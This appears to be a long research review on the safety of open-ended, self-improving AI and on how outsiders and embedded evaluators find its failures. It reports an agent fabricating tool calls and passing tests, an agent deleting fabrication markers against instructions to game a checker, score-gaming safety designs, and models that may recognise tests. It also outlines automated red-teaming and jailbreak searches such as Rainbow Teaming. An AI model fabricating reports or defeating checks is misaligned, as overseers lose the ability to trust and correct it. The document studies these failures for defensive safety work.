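| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive (always modifies the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement (the original agent makes every change) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy (always modifies the best agent so far) | 39.7% | 30.0% |

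Without its archive of earlier agents, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot, because a bad change made every later change harder. The full system could go back to an older agent and try again. It could also build on agents that were worse than their parents, and its best SWE-bench agent descends from two of these.

The experiments also showed how unpredictable self-modification is, producing figures that nobody could have worked out beforehand. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full system generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, an ability they needed to modify themselves again. Two other agents both tried to make the editor more precise, but they did it in different ways and scored 23.3% and 40.5%. These failures were harmless, since the system discarded the agents that couldn't edit code and kept searching.

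Zhang and colleagues used stricter safeguards than the builders of The AI Scientist had first reported. Agents ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and could modify only Python code within the experiment. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and kept a full record so they could trace and reverse them. Clune, Cong Lu and Robert Lange worked on both projects, so they may have learned from the earlier incidents, although the paper doesn't say so. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. They are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but write that scaled-up versions could be.

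### How an agent gamed a safety measure

The paper's most instructive failure is in Appendix H, where Zhang and colleagues used the system to work on a safety problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in their agents, sometimes fabricated its use of tools when it had a very long text to work from. It wrote out a command and a result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it had run no tests but reported that six had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why such speed was expected.

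Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could evolve agents that didn't fake tool use. They had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If those markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each. It earned the first by fabricating nothing, and could then earn the second by using tools every time it called the model. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

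Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average of 1.67 points without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logs to make fabrications easier to detect, and later agents in the line tried remedies such as deleting fabricated tool use from the text. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the underlying problem. It had removed the markers that the checker used to detect fabrications, although its instructions said not to change them.

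This was specification gaming in a new setting, and Zhang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law. It resembles the GenProg program that deleted its target files, since both removed evidence the scorer needed. Unlike GenProg's programs, which couldn't read instructions, this agent had been told in writing to leave the markers alone, and it disobeyed. Hiding the checker didn't fully protect the score either. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for how much it helped, so other builders can't judge how far to rely on it.

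The change also looked like routine tidying. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format. The model may or may not have intended to defeat the check, but Ofria's organisms show that intent isn't necessary, because selection rewards whatever gets past a test, for whatever reason. A reviewer who looked only for signs of deception in the agent's code could therefore have approved the change.

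A more reliable fix is to put everything the score depends on out of the agent's reach, as some later self-improving systems do. The system in *Infinity Machine* (2026), for example, rejects any modification that changes a protected file by even one byte. Engineers could have recommended this without seeing the Darwin Gödel Machine run, but the experiment gave them a concrete case in which an instruction and a hidden checker were not enough.

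Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make an agent's misalignment worse from one generation to the next. This is the most serious failure they discuss, but they haven't observed it. Their experiments were not a strong test of it, because the model never changed and the longest run they describe lasted 150 iterations.

### Failures in the search itself

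The failures in GenProg and the Darwin Gödel Machine could have occurred in any system that optimizes a score. Dharna and colleagues also describe two failures that affected the parts that make a system open-ended, the generator of new tasks and the archive.

One failure occurred in PAIRED, a training method that Michael Dennis and others introduced in 2020, four years before he co-led the DeepMind paper on open-endedness. In PAIRED, a generator designs tasks for two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The generator and the antagonist get more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. This is meant to produce tasks that the protagonist can't yet do but that are possible, since the antagonist can do them. Dennis and his colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, with the generator applying forces to it as it moved. The generator seemed to tell the two agents apart. It pushed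 the protagonist harder and made things easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in their scores without teaching the protagonist anything useful.

In hindsight, the rewards plainly encouraged this collusion. PAIRED's builders had not foreseen that the generator would be able to recognize the agents, but when they ran the system, it apparently could. They were the first to see the failure, but they never fully established how the generator recognized the agents. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which agent was controlling it. This bears out Clune's worry in 2019 that people who create a process may not understand what it produces.

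The other failure occurred in ACES, a 2024 system that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and another labels which of ten skills it requires. That label determines the puzzle's place in the archive, and the aim is to fill a place for every combination of skills. In one experiment, the builders started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model then began to add false comments to its puzzles, such as a comment that a simple script required tree traversal. The second model relied on these comments, so the archive filled up and appeared to hold a great variety of sophisticated puzzles, but most of the variety was false. The builders fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

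ACES comes closest to a failure peculiar to open-ended systems. Such systems have no fixed goal to check them against. They are supposed to produce variety, and in this case the record of variety was wrong. The general cause was again a measure that could be gamed, but the specific lesson for builders is that a model that judges novelty should not see the generator's description of its own work. Changing the starting archive revealed the failure, and that requires control over the system as well as access to its results.

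Builders may have to keep looking for failures as their methods improve. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. But the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this loophole. The agent wasn't an open-ended system, but stronger open-ended systems may also exploit flaws in a test that weaker ones didn't find.

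### What builders notice and what they publish

All these accounts come from people who chose which failures to report. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, including 16 new first-hand accounts and 10 from public sources. Neither collection counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how common these failures are. Both probably overrepresent entertaining failures. They also leave out failures that builders kept private, and companies that sell self-improving AI have an obvious reason not to disclose some of theirs.

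More basically, builders can report only the failures they notice, and they often noticed them because a result looked too good. GenProg's broken programs suddenly had perfect scores, and Ofria's copying rates rose when they should have stayed flat. In 1997, Robert Feldt became suspicious when an evolved controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier was nearly perfect almost at once. It was applying forces so large that the simulator overflowed and sometimes recorded them as zero. All of these builders might have missed a failure that raised a score by a believable amount.

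Builders sometimes catch failures that don't show up in the scores. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents learning to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents' scores rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the agents play, they saw them running out of the area where the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well.

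Failures that don't show up in a system's scores matter most for safety, because a dangerous system might also score normally. Finding them requires examining what the agents do, which people other than the builders can do if the records are available. Zhang and colleagues have promised to release the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and full logs, including every agent's changes to itself, which would let others search for failures the builders missed.

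## Can people who do not build these systems find the same failures?

Builders' accounts can't be used to test the knowledge premise, because they don't show what others would have missed or found too late. Better evidence comes from people who studied open-ended and self-modifying systems without building them, by reasoning about them, testing downloaded copies or inspecting a company's work from the inside.

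### What reasoning alone can find

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, set out the dangers of open-ended AI without running any experiments. They work at CISPA, a German center for computer security research, and at Microsoft. They sort the dangers into seven groups:

- Unpredictability. Nobody can foresee a system's later artifacts, which might include the recipe for a new virus.
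- Creativity against control. Guidance restricts the search, and it goes out of date as the system changes.
- Misalignment. A system's goals can drift, and parts that are safe separately can do harm together.
- Traceability. Small changes have cascading effects, so people struggle to reproduce a result or find its cause.
- Resource constraints. Complex artifacts cost more to check and may turn out to be useless.
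- Trade-offs. Designers can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once.
- Social and human risks. Discoveries may arrive faster than society can absorb them, and it may be unclear who is to blame for harm.

Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed. They assume that when an observer has a lower error on an artifact, the observer also gave that artifact a higher probability. The definition guarantees that some later artifact will have a higher expected error, so some later artifact must also have a lower expected probability:

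$$\forall\, t<t'\ \exists\, t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t'})]>\mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t^*})]$$

Here M_t is the observer's model at time t, and P is the probability this model assigns to an artifact A. Anyone can check this step by hand.

The step from unpredictability to danger is weaker. The observer in the formula stopped learning at time t. Under the other half of the definition, learnability, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes later, so an attentive supervisor can predict later artifacts better than the observer in the formula can. People can also predict some properties of an artifact without predicting the artifact itself, just as they knew AlphaGo's moves would be legal without being able to foresee them.

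Sheth and colleagues could draw up all seven groups without building a system themselves, but they relied on people who had built them. Their account of misalignment borrows from Ecoffet and colleagues. To illustrate how hard results are to reproduce, they cite a project in which users bred pictures from random starting images, and pictures that resembled real objects were very hard to find. They also thank Joel Lehman, one of the field's founders, for discussing the paper with them.

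Their categories cover some of the failures that builders reported. They warn that people may not notice when a system's output has stopped being interesting, which is close to what happened in ACES, the puzzle generator whose archive filled up with puzzles that only appeared varied. They also warn about interactions between a system's parts, and in PAIRED the task generator favored one agent over the other. These warnings can help a researcher decide where to look, but fixing a failure usually requires knowing its mechanism. For example, nobody could have worked out from them that the model labelling ACES puzzles shouldn't be given the comments in the code.

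The revised ICML 2026 *Position* paper says the challenges of open-ended AI "differ qualitatively" from those of static models. A definition can't settle whether they do, because static models can also be hard to predict and control. To find out, researchers have to compare the same agent before and after it changes itself.

### Testing systems that others built

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on systems that other groups had built. They define misevolution as self-improvement that takes an agent in an unintended and possibly harmful direction. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (how the agent organizes the steps of a task).

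Their clearest result concerns memory. SE-Agent is a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts and reuses them. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on a set of real programming problems. They then gave it requests for harmful code from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen:

| SE-Agent | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before evolution, with no memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
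| After evolution, with its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |

The underlying model never changed. The agent only had more text to read, which it had written while doing ordinary programming. Fewer than half of the requests that it no longer refused led to a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the damage, although the rise in successful attacks is still large.

It is less certain that self-evolution caused all of it. The agent had no strategies before self-evolution and several afterwards, and any long passage about coding might make a model more likely to write code. Giving the agent a similar amount of human-written advice instead would distinguish between the two explanations.

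Shao and colleagues also tested systems that retrain their own models. One was Absolute-Zero, in which a single model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested became less safe after self-training. When they trained two 7-billion-parameter models themselves, using the builders' published method, and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety fell gradually. Some of the models were base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so their decline is weak evidence that self-training erases safety training.

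The loss was easier to see in SEAgent, a separate system that learns to operate a computer. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterward, it followed such instructions and clicked on phishing sites.

In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote an agent's past experiences by hand. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the actions with the best record did not serve the current user. Leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose those actions in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. These cases show that agents follow bad lessons, but not how often they would write such lessons themselves. Shao and colleagues report similar results from simulated conversations in which the agent built its own memory.

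Agents also created and reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

Outsiders could find these failures by measuring something the systems weren't designed to improve, which required no experience of building agents. SE-Agent's programming problems include no harmful requests, so its score could rise while it became less likely to refuse such requests. A builder who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

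However, Shao and colleagues needed the models and methods that builders had published, so they couldn't have tested a system that a company kept private. Most of the agents also work on tasks that people set, so the results are better evidence about self-modification than about open-endedness.

### Expertise without practice

Sociologists have long studied how much people can know about a field without working in it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with people who do it. People gain interactional expertise by talking with practitioners at length. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their research. In a test published in 2006, he and one of these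 physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell which one was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

If open-ended AI is similar, a safety researcher could learn to judge a builder's claims without writing an open-ended search. The researcher could tell whether a proposed safeguard was plausible and which results should cause concern. But the test of judgment and conversation that Collins passed didn't require him to notice anything physicists had overlooked, and a safety researcher must notice what builders have overlooked to find a new failure. A researcher who learns from conversation also depends on builders to notice failures and be willing to discuss them.

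Some knowledge is hard to pass on in words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied British laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one.

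Tacit knowledge supports the knowledge premise, because years of running searches may teach builders to recognize wrong results in ways they couldn't write down. But the laser is an imperfect comparison. Software can be copied exactly, which is why Shao and colleagues could repeat Absolute-Zero's training from published code. Also, the laboratories lacked the skill of making a laser work. A builder who can make an AI system work doesn't necessarily know how it could do harm, and may not check once it works. Tacit knowledge therefore gives builders a bigger advantage in improving a system than in testing its refusals.

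Donald MacKenzie examined a related question, who doubts a technology most, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. He observed that the people who produced knowledge about a missile's accuracy were well aware of its uncertainties. People who were committed to the missile program but didn't produce that knowledge had far fewer doubts. Opponents of the program and supporters of rival weapons had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

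Some people in this dispute fit the pattern. Clune builds self-improving AI and has lost sleep over it, while Sheth and colleagues criticize it from a distance. Investors who have read a company's safety promises, but not its logs, would be in the trough. A safety researcher who joined such a company and then wrote its policies from colleagues' summaries might be there too, and could end up more confident than both the colleagues and the critics. Working there would make the researcher more doubtful only if they worked directly with the evidence.

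Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modelers, found that modelers were sometimes less able to identify their models' shortcomings than some scientists who used the models. This casts doubt on the trough's other implication, that builders are the best judges of their own systems. Builders' doubts are therefore worth hearing, but someone independent needs to check the claims they are confident about.

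### Inside access without building

Researchers can also work inside a company without building its systems. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model may already have done damage inside the company, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by questioning the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

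*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff used a model designed for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to develop better tests. Outsiders couldn't have found these failures at the time because only OpenAI had the model, but the staff found them by using the model rather than building it.

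Companies can overlook failures in their own records as well. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff then found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. They came across it because they were gathering material for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

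In its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted minor misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR suspected that the assessment had missed others, partly because the model might have recognized when Anthropic was testing it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

Withheld material can change a reviewer's conclusions. For the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from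 the public version led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The METR reviewers reached this conclusion by reading a document, and did not need to train a model or visit the company. Someone who read only the public report would not have had the same evidence, even with experience building open-ended systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

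Anthropic has since let METR see much more. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. The six team members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

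METR published two reports on Anthropic in November, both on the use of AI to speed up AI research, the part of a lab's work closest to recursive self-improvement. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers saw a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. They agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

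Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. The October review, which relied on much less access, had come out without redactions. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but readers had to rely more on its judgment.

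Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an OpenAI security incident, argues against relying on evaluators' judgment in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that readers should only have to trust evaluators not to lie, and should be able to judge the evidence themselves. Scientists outside the companies bring different experience and have less to gain from rapid progress, but they can contribute little while the companies know so much more than they do. Publishing the evidence would also help people tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

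OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it named four organizations whose staff would work with its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The terms differ between organizations:

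| Organization | What it can examine | Limits on what it reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its logs and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, with a team of six for four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
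| Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but the public won't learn what it finds there. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on them, but other safety researchers won't be able to learn from them, so the restriction could matter a great deal. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

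Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Collins and Evans's work gives her view some support, since people acquire interactional expertise through this kind of unplanned conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

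### What each kind of knowledge requires

Researchers can identify broad types of failure, criticize a definition or test a published agent for harmful behavior without building experience or inside access. Outsiders may test agents better than builders do, because they have no reason to focus on what the builders were trying to improve. Safety researchers can learn much of what they would want to know about published systems from this kind of work.

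Outsiders need access to learn what happens inside a company before release, including how a model behaves in daily use, whether anyone monitors it and how much it speeds up research. They can't learn this by building an open-ended system elsewhere. A university researcher who has run dozens of searches still knows less about Anthropic's monitoring than METR's reviewers do. Access requires the company's consent, while studying a downloaded model does not, and the agreements with METR and OpenAI's other assessors cover only two companies.

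Building is most useful for questions that researchers can answer only by changing a system and running it again. Removing the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine showed how much the search depended on it, and Ofria had to try varying his test's inputs before he learned that this wasn't enough. Even for these questions, having control of a working system matters more than having invented it. With released code and enough computing power, an outsider can run the same kind of experiment, as Shao and colleagues did when they tracked Absolute-Zero's decline.

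Outsiders can therefore find these failures too, but they might find them too late, because they usually start work after a system's release. A delay of some months did little harm with a small coding model, but a system that helps to train its own successor could do damage before outsiders had a copy to test. Somebody has to look for failures while such a system is still running in private, but an evaluator with good access and freedom to report could do that as well as a builder.

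## Do open-ended methods make other AI systems safer?

An evaluator with good access still needs a way to look for failures, and people who build open-ended systems may be able to supply one. This is the tool premise. In his 2026 essay, Clune supports it with three programs that he writes help developers both find and patch failures: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. The experiments support the claim about finding failures better than the claim about patching them. The programs also date from 2024 and 2025, and the models they probed are now far behind the best.

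### Rainbow Teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues automated red teaming for language models. Most of them worked at Meta, and one was Tim Rocktäschel, Clune's future co-founder.

Their archive is a grid of 100 cells. One axis lists ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists ten styles of prompt, such as role play or misspelling. Each cell holds the strongest prompt found so far for its combination. The underlying algorithm, MAP-Elites, is one that Clune helped devise in 2015. Each round of the search has five steps:

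1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then its style.
3. The program discards the rewritten prompt if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

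Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. When Samvelyan and colleagues made the program write each prompt from scratch, or kept it from moving prompts between cells, fewer attacks succeeded.

After 2,000 rounds of Rainbow Teaming, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures depend on how the answers are judged. In a separate test on 100 specified harmful behaviors, one automatic classifier counted 66 successful attacks and another counted 8. Rainbow Teaming beat an earlier automated method, PAIR, according to both classifiers, so the comparison is more reliable than either count.

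Samvelyan and colleagues then tried to repair one of the models, Llama 2-chat 7B. They ran the search 15 times, which gave them 1,500 prompts. A larger model wrote refusals to 1,200 of these, and they trained the smaller model on the refusals. They tested the result in two ways:

| Attacks on the model | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 prompts left out of training | 92% | 0.3% |
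| A new search against the retrained model | 92% | 39% |

The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The results of the two safety tests differ so much because the 300 prompts came from searches against the old model. A real attacker would look for whatever still works, so 39% is the better estimate of the remaining risk. That is still a large improvement, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and retraining to reduce the risk further.

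### Automated Capability Discovery

A person had to choose Rainbow Teaming's risk categories, so the search wasn't directed at dangers nobody had listed. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject, without a fixed list. The same model can play both roles.

The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist reads a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a way to score answers. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. It then compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". Finally, the subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a capability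 if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the scientist that invents tasks and the model that attempts them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. As the scientist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. A single scientist therefore misses some tasks, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several.

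People recruited online checked the tasks that GPT-4o had set itself and considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic judge's scores matched these people's judgments fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is 1 when the judge passes exactly the answers that people pass, and it falls when the judge passes wrong answers or rejects right ones. The judge passed slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people less often on the tasks they found very difficult. The lower agreement on difficult tasks is a serious weakness for safety testing, because the abilities that worry evaluators most, such as advanced hacking, are also hard to score.

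GPT-4o seems to have made a mistake in one of the answers that Lu and colleagues highlight as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. It had to identify a solid object from three views, and the side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered that it was a square pyramid, which looks like a plain triangle from the side.

They recommend using the program to supplement existing safety tests. The failures they highlight are mostly mistakes in arithmetic and in following instructions. Developers would want to know about these mistakes, but finding them is weak evidence that the program would find a dangerous ability that evaluators had missed.

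### Foundation Model Self-Play

In the third of Clune's examples, a language model writes code for both sides of a contest. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested this on Gandalf, a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. The search found attackers that beat each of the first six levels of defense, but none that beat the seventh and last, which combines several earlier defenses. When the researchers asked the model for new attacks without telling it how earlier ones had done, it never got past level four, so the feedback helped it find stronger attacks.

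Feedback made no such difference to defense. Within ten rounds, the search produced defenders that stopped all 18 strong test attackers. The version without feedback also blocked them. The defenders had to keep answering harmless questions, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. Dharna, Lu and Clune conclude that automated self-play would probably close security holes as soon as it found them. But the 18 attackers couldn't adapt to the new defenses. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, attacks from a new search still succeeded 39% of the time after the model had learned to refuse nearly all of the old ones.

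### Evolving safer agents

Researchers can also use open-ended search to design safer agents. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) left the language model unchanged and evolved the scaffold around it, here the code that organizes several model instances into a team. The search started with seven human designs, including one in which the instances debate each other. In each of 20 rounds, a language model produced ten new designs by altering or combining existing ones. The program grouped similar designs and, within each group, favored those with the best trade-offs between safety and ability.

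Rosser and Foerster ran this search three times, with a different test of ability each time. They report an average safety improvement of 79.4%. The scores behind that average, all out of 100, vary a great deal:

| Ability test | Safety, best starting design | Safety, evolved design | Ability, best starting design | Ability, evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 40.8 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
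| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.8 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.8 | 49.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 |

Safety more than doubled in the DROP and MMLU runs. In the GPQA run it rose by about a fifth, and the margins of error overlap. Rosser and Foerster write that the evolved designs kept or improved their ability, but the safest DROP design scored 16 points below the best starting design. The MMLU design also became less helpful, scoring 76.0 on a separate test on which every starting design scored at least 85. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, cites the 79.4% average as evidence that scaffold design matters for safety. The DROP and MMLU results support that, but the average doesn't show the much smaller gain on GPQA or the loss of ability on DROP.

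Some designs gamed the safety score. One reached 95.2 partly by refusing questions outside its specialty, and its helpfulness fell to 49.6. Rosser and Foerster caught this because they also measured helpfulness, and they excluded such designs when choosing the best ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's builders had a similar problem with the agent that removed the markers exposing its fabrications. An evolutionary search for safety will tend to find such shortcuts, so builders need a second measure that the search isn't optimizing.

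### Preventing an agent from learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, because that goal earned nearly as much reward in training as the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to prevent it by changing which environments an agent trains in.

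They use the example of a mouse in a maze that earns a reward for reaching cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. The difference shows up in the mouse's regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. For a mouse following policy π in maze θ, with V as the expected reward, regret is

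$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is somewhere else.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward. Suppose total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner. Always going to the corner then lowers the mouse's average reward by at most α. Because training is never perfect, suppose it can stop once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with a mouse that goes to the corner wherever the cheese is.

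Minimax regret training has an adversary choose the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and trains the mouse to minimize that regret. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle behave perfectly in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the mouse's regret is at most ε in every maze, however rare. It therefore stays within ε of the best possible reward on any later mix of those mazes.

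Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless mazes that distinguished it from the right one made up about 10% of training in two games, or 1% in the third. The strongest regret method edits mazes much as POET altered its obstacle courses. Agents trained with it learned the right goal in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the starting mazes distinguished the two goals.

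That result relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible reward in each maze, which nobody can do for most real tasks. When the method instead estimated that reward from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. The estimates were misleading because agents rarely did well by chance in the mazes that mattered. The method also assumes that trainers can create situations that separate the right goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct in those situations. The proof is a good reason to develop the method further, but the method isn't yet ready for training a frontier model.

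### Use in 2026

At least one frontier lab now routinely uses models to test other models, though its tool is simpler than an open-ended search. Anthropic released the tool, Petri, in October 2025. An automated agent holds long conversations with a target model, using simulated users and tools, and Petri then scores the target's behavior. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and reported that the UK AI Security Institute had used the tool in its research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

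Like Automated Capability Discovery, Petri has one model examine another. But Anthropic describes it as a way for researchers to test their own hypotheses about a model, and its tests start from given scenarios. Petri is therefore better evidence for automated testing in general than for open-endedness. Labs don't publish all their methods, so some may also use open-ended searches internally.

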